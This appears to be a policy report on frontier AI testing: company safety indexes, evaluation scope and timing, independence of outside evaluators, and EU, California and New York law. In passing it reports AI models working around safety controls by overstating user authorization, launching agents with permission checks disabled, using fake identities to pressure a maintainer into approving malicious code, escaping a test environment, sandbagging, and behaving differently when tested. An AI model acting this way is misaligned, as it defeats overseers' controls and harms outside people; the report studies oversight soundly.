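The average somewhat overstates the companies' performance. Fourteen of them got full marks for helping people recognize AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. The count of two is a little unfair, though, because some of the 16 mostly do not develop models. Two of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' own association, had tested for the full list (33 percent).

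The first seven AI companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Companies that volunteered early for the HPV Challenge also did better than those that joined later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven AI companies' practices already matched their promises. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that the promises changed anything.

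Companies can fairly object that this scoring relies on public evidence, when only one of the eight promises was about publishing information. A company may have run tests and not reported them. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model, but a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail. Wang and colleagues accept that a zero means only that they found no public evidence.

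### Two broader indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgment. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3 on nine developers, using 37 indicators and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded the developers in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

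The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI developers on risk assessment, the graded area most closely related to evaluation coverage. None scored above a C+, and four failed. The highest grade for information sharing was a B+.

A developer could object that the institute campaigns on AI risks and that some of its graders are outspoken critics of the industry. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one strict grader lowered a company's grade. The overall grades cover governance and transparency as well as testing. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they are not a certification of how safely any particular model works.

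The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, according to aicatnews' summary of the same title. The researchers had made several indicators harder since the previous edition, which may explain part of the fall.

Seven of the 13 companies submitted a report on their own model, and the researchers wrote the other six. Anthropic did not submit one but later came first in the safety index, so a company that does not submit a report may still publish a lot. The index also dates quickly, since it scored OpenAI on o3 and xAI on Grok 3, and both companies have since replaced those models.

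These researchers worked mainly from company disclosures, much as EPA's reviewers worked from summaries of chemical studies. None of the researchers ran their own tests of a model's dangers.

### Which risks developers test for

The federal process under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. The two developers with the best grades test for a good deal more.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports tests for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research and attempts to evade oversight. Mythos is the same model as Fable, which is for general use, but has looser safeguards and is for vetted organizations. Anthropic also tested for harm to ordinary users, including how the model responds to people who mention self-harm or eating disorders.

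OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's abilities in biology, chemistry, hacking, and helping to improve AI. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well the model's behavior matched what people wanted and how easily people could monitor it. Apollo Research, a private testing group, looked for "sandbagging," or deliberately doing badly on a test.

So the federal process assesses again a risk that both companies already examine. That could still be valuable, because the National Security Agency knows things about hacking that the companies do not. But the federal process's narrow scope matters more for developers that test less. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research, and no procedure for using dangerous test results in release decisions.

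### Conclusions from earlier models

AI developers have a milder version of the read-across that chemical companies used. The table shows how Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1.

| What Anthropic did | Parts of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Tested the final version | Hacking, designing RNA sequences, predicting whether virus shells will assemble, responses to harmful requests |
| Relied largely on an earlier version | Exercises in which experts tried to plan attacks, automated tests on known biological weapons |
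| Started from an earlier conclusion | The model's ability to help with known weapons, the overall risk that it acts against its developer's wishes |
| Left out | Automated AI research tasks |

Anthropic had good reason to have the experts use an earlier version without safeguards against dangerous requests. The final model refuses many of these requests, which would make it look less capable than it is.

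But the substitution may have made the final model look safer. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, partly because the model had few original ideas and made overoptimistic plans. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version the experts used. It says this modestly reduces its confidence, and it is working on the problem. Someone who reads only the card's summary of findings could miss this, because Anthropic writes there that it ran all the evaluations on the final version.

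It left out the AI research tasks because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on them. It relied instead on other evidence, including its staff's experience working with the model.

Anthropic's conclusions also build on one another. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5 and finds it no more capable overall. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 compares that model with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had compared with Mythos 5. Each time, Anthropic found only a modest difference in the biological tests. Several modest gains can add up to a large one, so comparing each model only with the previous one is not enough.

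Anthropic runs new tests on each of these models, so its practice is better than most chemical read-across. In the HPV Challenge, an estimate usually replaced a test, whereas Anthropic mostly uses earlier models to interpret new results. The exception is its overall assessment of whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the risk level from its August report, which covered its models as of July 15. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had again presented this risk as a change from an earlier assessment.

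OpenAI ran new tests in all three of its main risk areas for GPT-5.6 and reported about 11 pages of results on each area. Its reliance on earlier work is clearer in the card for a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI describes its overall approach to reducing that model's risks as similar to its approach for earlier models in the series, and mainly compares it with GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Models that escape testing

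The 2023 White House promises applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market. For the eight companies that signed in September, the threshold was instead the company's own most powerful model. Neither wording covered smaller or cheaper versions.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. That exemption looks riskier now that OpenAI has rated GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its everyday models, "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical abilities. It was the first model in that line to reach either rating, and OpenAI did publish a system card for it.

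Anthropic has a narrower exemption, under which it may skip its most laborious work for models that do not advance the frontier. This work includes "uplift trials," which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model of this kind, more capable than earlier Sonnets but behind the company's larger models. Skipping these tests is reasonable if the larger model is more dangerous in every relevant way. There is reason for some caution about that assumption, because Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 posed more risk of misaligned behavior than earlier Sonnets, although the level was still very low.

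A model's name does not always identify which version evaluators tested. In August 2026, OpenAI put a more capable version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while leaving the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate system card for the update, distinguishes the two versions by month. Anyone counting tested models by name would still count one instead of two. EPA had the same difficulty with nanomaterials, because one chemical could be many different materials.

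Open-weight models are the largest gap. The Future of Life Institute told DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, which all release such models, to publish a full safety framework. Z.ai had promised one at Seoul, but the institute found in 2026 that the company had none. A framework is only a plan for testing, and a developer could run good tests without one. But outsiders would have little idea what the developer would do if a test went badly, and it cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

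### How long outside testers get

METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 is the best recent example of timely outside testing. METR dated its observations September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. If Anthropic received the results on September 23, it had them 47 days before release.

METR tested an early version of the model through a programming interface (API), and Anthropic supplied some further information. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. But Anthropic had almost seven more weeks to change the model. Findings from early tests are easier to act on, while a later version is closer to the one the public will use.

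It is better to give outside assessors both early versions of a model and the final candidates for release than only one of these. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had provided both for its o3 model.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after allowing several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for tests a computer can mark, but automation does not help much in finding dangers nobody has thought to test for.

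Developers have also published results late. Google let the public use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Google said the delay was because the release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Outsiders could not check the results before people started using the models, though these delays do not prove that the companies tested late.

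Anthropic now has a policy of publishing a system card with each release. OpenAI published a safety overview on the day it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Late publication seems to be less of a problem for these two companies than it was for the industry as a whole in 2025.

A staged release makes "before release" harder to define. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing during the preview, so some outsiders had the model before testing was complete. This is still sensible because the company can fix problems or stop the rollout while only a few organizations have access.

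Timely results are also less useful if nothing can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

### Thirty days and a crowded calendar

While the executive order was still a draft, some industry officials pushed for 14 days of government testing time instead of the order's 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

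The table uses Anthropic's releases to illustrate how that would work. The dates come from Anthropic's system cards and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column treats the release date as the end of the testing period, although an earlier release to trusted partners would end that period sooner.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous release listed | Start of a 30-day test |
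|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | May 31 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 | June 24 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | August 2 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | August 23 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 48 | October 10 |

The average gap is 33 days, and two of the four gaps are shorter than 30. The short gaps don't rule out a 30-day test, because a company can work on several models at once. METR finished its observations on Mythos 5.2 the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

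However, the evaluators would have little time between tests. If they had spent 30 days on each of these five releases, they would have been testing at least one Anthropic model for 135 of the 162 days between May 31 and November 9. Five developers releasing at this pace would keep four or five models in testing at any time. The real workload is probably lighter, since only models above the government's secret threshold for hacking ability count toward it.

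The 30 days of government testing may not delay a release at all if they overlap with the company's own final tests. But if the company has to finish the model before the 30 days begin, it loses nearly a full release cycle. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to hand over an early version, which again means testing a model that can still change.

OpenAI has been releasing at a similar pace. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, and the ChatGPT update and GPT-6 Astra followed at four-week intervals, on August 6 and September 3. According to the *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

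Astra is the first obvious candidate for the new federal testing process. A full 30 days of testing before September 3 would have had to start by August 4, only one day after a White House official confirmed that the tests were ready. CAISI could have started sooner under its older agreement with OpenAI.

### Use inside the company

A company's own staff usually use a model well before the public does. Anthropic's researchers and engineers, for example, used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release. The company treated that experience as its most important evidence that the model was not close to replacing those staff.

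Staff use of a model before release is a form of testing, but it also exposes the company to problems that tests have not yet found. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the task its user had set. They still happened before release, inside the company whose systems hold the model.

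Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that some kinds of misaligned behavior are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use. The report also covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad staff use, not after. An incident that month involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave OpenAI a stronger reason to act. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

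In November, OpenAI set out new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into three stages, research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. It also monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools.

OpenAI's review before staff use is an improvement because it gives the company an earlier point at which to stop, but OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it. The review also means that an outside evaluation can finish before the public release and still be too late for the first important decision, which is whether to let staff use the model. The federal process does not address this, since its 30 days are tied to the model's release to trusted partners.

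OpenAI suggests going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue certain training runs. OpenAI says it is still working toward full "safety cases," which are detailed arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

### Developers' choices and testers' limits

Developers could close several of these gaps fairly easily. Z.ai could write the framework it promised, xAI could test whether its models can do AI research, and any developer could publish how many days outside testers had and which model version they tested. The government, rather than developers, chose to restrict the federal process to hacking.

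Other gaps would remain even if every developer cooperated, because some tests are no longer hard enough. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR could still recognize a much stronger model, but not measure precisely how much stronger it was. It is developing longer tasks.

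Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. A version with its safeguards removed scored high enough to suggest a dangerous ability. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its limit and used simulated people as targets. The company had covered the risk with a test but still did not know whether the model could run such a campaign.

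Experts are also scarce, so a longer testing period would help only if enough of them were available to do the testing. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic describes, two found Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it zero. One more rating could change the overall result. The main exercise comparing generalist biologists with specialists had five biologists working for 16 hours.

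The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing federally funded research centers into the government's process because they already have secure facilities and technical staff, though it acknowledges that another assessor would also take time. In November, OpenAI announced a different approach in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on site at the company. Evaluators already on site can start before a model is finished. But METR also tests Anthropic's models, and it cannot put the same people in every developer's office.

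## Can outsiders believe the results of voluntary AI evaluations?

In November 2026, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could not check this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

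How far an outsider should trust a result depends on who chose the tests, who ran them, who paid for them, how much the evaluators could see, and who could withhold the findings from the public. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control all of these. They work in the AI evaluation field, which would gain from stronger rules on outside evaluation, but the terms that evaluators have published mostly support their conclusion.

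### Who chooses the tests

Developers choose most of the tests and decide when to involve outsiders. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI promised to have outsiders test a model's safeguards if it decided that a release warranted this and good testers were available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework a score of 25 percent for its commitment to having outsiders replicate tests.

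Outside groups have more say in the program OpenAI announced in November 2026. METR, one of its four assessors, is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments within limits agreed with OpenAI, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

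A developer can still change the scope of an evaluation after it starts. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders know about this only because METR was free to report it.

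### Who runs them, and who pays

The best-known private evaluators often work for free. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Transluce, which like METR is one of OpenAI's four assessors, is taking none from OpenAI. Both accept free use of the developer's models or computers. METR can afford this because it has other funding. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

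An evaluator that turns down a fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the developer's permission to do the next evaluation. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Dependence on access is probably more serious than dependence on fees, because losing access could be worse than losing a client for a group that exists to study frontier models.

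Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing close social ties between evaluators and company staff, who often have similar ideas about which risks matter. An honest evaluator who shares the developer's assumptions can miss what the developer missed.

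Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least clearly independent of OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Researchers can test released models without an agreement, but they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Some have called for a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith testing.

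### How much evaluators can see

The simplest access lets an evaluator send prompts to a model and read its answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that such tests miss some risks. Evaluators may also need to see the model's reasoning, its training data, or how it processes information internally. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how developers typically limit evaluators' access, technical information and time.

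In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access," but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

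Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

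By early December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would still be useful if readers did not mistake it for a pass. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a formal result, so that a company cannot get a better result by withholding information.

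Outside evaluators can miss problems even with full access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test, so a good result deserves less confidence than it would if the model could not tell it was being tested.

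### What the public gets to read

Apollo Research plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits an essential part of the deal.

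Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap because staff use can expose a company to a model's dangers well before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

These terms bar a developer from rewriting the evaluators' conclusions but let it remove the evidence for them. Readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgment, and METR acknowledged that its report on Anthropic required more of this trust than was ideal.

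Private access can still expose a misleading public statement. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

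The difference matters because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the chemical programs, outsiders could find more problems when they could see more of the evidence. Public commenters on the HPV Challenge pointed out missing tests and poorly justified categories, but confidentiality claims left outsiders little chance of finding similar weaknesses in new-chemical notices.

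### Tests by developers, private evaluators and governments

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic could draw on all its own models, staff and records for the report, and part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the argument's conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR had also seen material that the public had not, including an internal review of the report and the list of survey questions.

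METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence, including results from METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. So the review improved the report on a model that people were already using, and METR described no change to the model.

METR, a private evaluator, later spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal records on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, but called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Because METR was studying the pace of research rather than a model awaiting release,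 its work did not directly test whether Anthropic would fix a flaw or delay a launch.

Government institutes have reported similar limits. When the American and British institutes published their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

Their work with OpenAI in 2025 is more informative about what changed. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and tested it further after release. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and the company fixed them within one business day. The British institute, which had access to versions with some protections removed, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

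These results are encouraging, but much of the public detail comes from OpenAI, which has good reason to publicize problems it fixed quickly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institutes also raised problems that OpenAI did not fix.

Developers sometimes disclose embarrassing results from government tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic disclosed one from a test by the British institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

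Three examples are too few to show which kind of evaluator is best, but they suggest that outsiders can get a specific security flaw fixed more easily than they can change a company's overall judgment of risk. A security flaw is easy to demonstrate and may cost the company little to fix, while a finding that a model is too dangerous to release is harder to prove and far more expensive to act on.

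### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The federal process under Executive Order 14409 gives outsiders much less to examine. The NSA's director sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists argued that this weakens the process because no qualified outsider can catch mistakes.

If the NSA's tests missed an important type of attack, a model that was very good at it could fall below the threshold. Its developer would then have no reason to offer the government 30 days of testing. The public would not know that the tests had failed, or even that anyone had run them on that model.

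The NSA's double role of writing a standard and applying it is not unusual. EPA wrote its test rules for chemicals and judged the resulting data. But EPA had to publish its reasons and take comments, and manufacturers could challenge a rule in court. The NSA faces no such public check, which is a bigger problem than its double role.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services that an outside assessor has checked. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a model.

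Publishing those criteria should be fairly easy, because they need not reveal anything about the tests. The proposal for assessors would solve only part of the problem, because the centers would be independent of AI developers but not of the government. They work under Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could probably catch a technical error, but they would be less able to resist political pressure over a particular company's model.

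The federal process can still be useful to the government and the developers even if it convinces no one else. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, where the two sides share information about risks, from accountability, which usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organization favors independent self-regulation by industry, but the distinction applies equally to a government program.

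### The case for secrecy

Some results are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped a novice make a pathogen could help another novice do the same. Attackers can use an unfixed security flaw as soon as they learn of it. Publishing the test questions can also ruin the test, because developers can train their models on them, deliberately or not.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show evaluators this information and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

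Each additional evaluator adds a place where secrets could leak. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

These are good reasons to withhold test questions, attack methods and model internals. They seldom justify hiding which risks the evaluators tested, which version of the model they used, how long they had, who paid them, or whether they considered the missing evidence important. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

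Secrecy that serves both safety and profit is harder to judge. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. A company might withhold such information because it worries about a dangerous race or because it wants to protect its commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Someone without a stake in the company would have to read the unredacted report and judge whether each deletion was necessary.

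### What would make the Accord's auditors independent?

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord calls for outside auditors but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter qualifications, but without these definitions, two companies could still meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

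An auditor would need at least the following protections:

- **Appointment.** The managers whose work is under review should not choose or dismiss the auditor. The Accord's independent board committees could do it, although a body outside the company would be better. The food industry's flavor panel shows the problem with letting an industry pick its own experts.
- **Money.** The auditor should not own shares in the company, depend on it for much of its income or have helped design the controls under review. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the payer from the evaluator by using a common fund.
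- **Distance.** Auditors should rotate, and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that nuclear power, banking supervision and financial auditing already have rules of this kind.
- **Access.** The auditor should decide what evidence it needs, and a neutral party should settle disputes. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with binding powers.
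- **Publication.** The auditor should be free to publish an unfavorable conclusion and to explain how any redactions affected it.

OpenAI has presented its use of four assessors as part of how it meets its Accord commitments. The assessors meet some of these conditions. For example, Transluce is unpaid, and Apollo can publish unfavorable findings. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and in Transluce's case it also approves individual staff members and decides how much more they can see.

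Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the two companies partnered to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture may well have the staff and experience for the work, but it would need to explain how it can judge a business partner impartially.

Audits would be more convincing if every auditor followed the same rules, rather than terms each company negotiates for itself. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has recommended that AI auditors disclose their methods and their criteria for independence, and has suggested there may be a case for certifying qualified auditors. The Accord's signatories must hire their auditors by December 31, so the first auditors will probably start work under whatever terms the companies accept.

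## Is AI model testing becoming a legal duty?

The European Union has required developers to test the most powerful AI models since August 2025. No American law in force requires any particular test. California makes the largest developers publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York is due to do the same from January 2027.

| Law | Must the developer test? | Must it publish a testing policy? | Maximum fine | In force |
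|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Yes | No general duty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Only as its own policy promises | Yes | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only as its own policy promises | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

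### What Europe requires

The AI Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

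These duties cover more hazards than the American process under Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, as well as cyber offence.

The act doesn't specify which tests developers must run, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

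Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is much like one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Developers could use the second exception often, because qualified evaluators are scarce.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. In this respect the AI Act is weaker than REACH, which bars companies from selling chemicals they have not registered. But after release, the AI Office can demand information and, if the answers fall short, evaluate the model itself using outside experts and the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine in the table above, which comes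 from WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

### The AI Office's first months

The office gained these powers on August 2, 2026. It had said it would rely first on informal talks with developers, but it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

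Some requests concerned the security of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), these were aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published the required summaries of their training data. A legal backstop is supposed to reach such companies. EPA had a similar power to demand unpublished studies, but waited eight years before using it on the makers of orphan chemicals.

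The office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about outside evaluation as well as security.

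Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, while many of the act's duties concern models on the European market. If the act does not apply, European law may have the same gap as the American process, which does not cover a company's own use of a model before release.

A Commission spokesman warned on September 11 that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The only steps made public so far are requests for information.

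### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

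SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a developer's framework binding, but the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises detailed outside testing takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider it "where appropriate," so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

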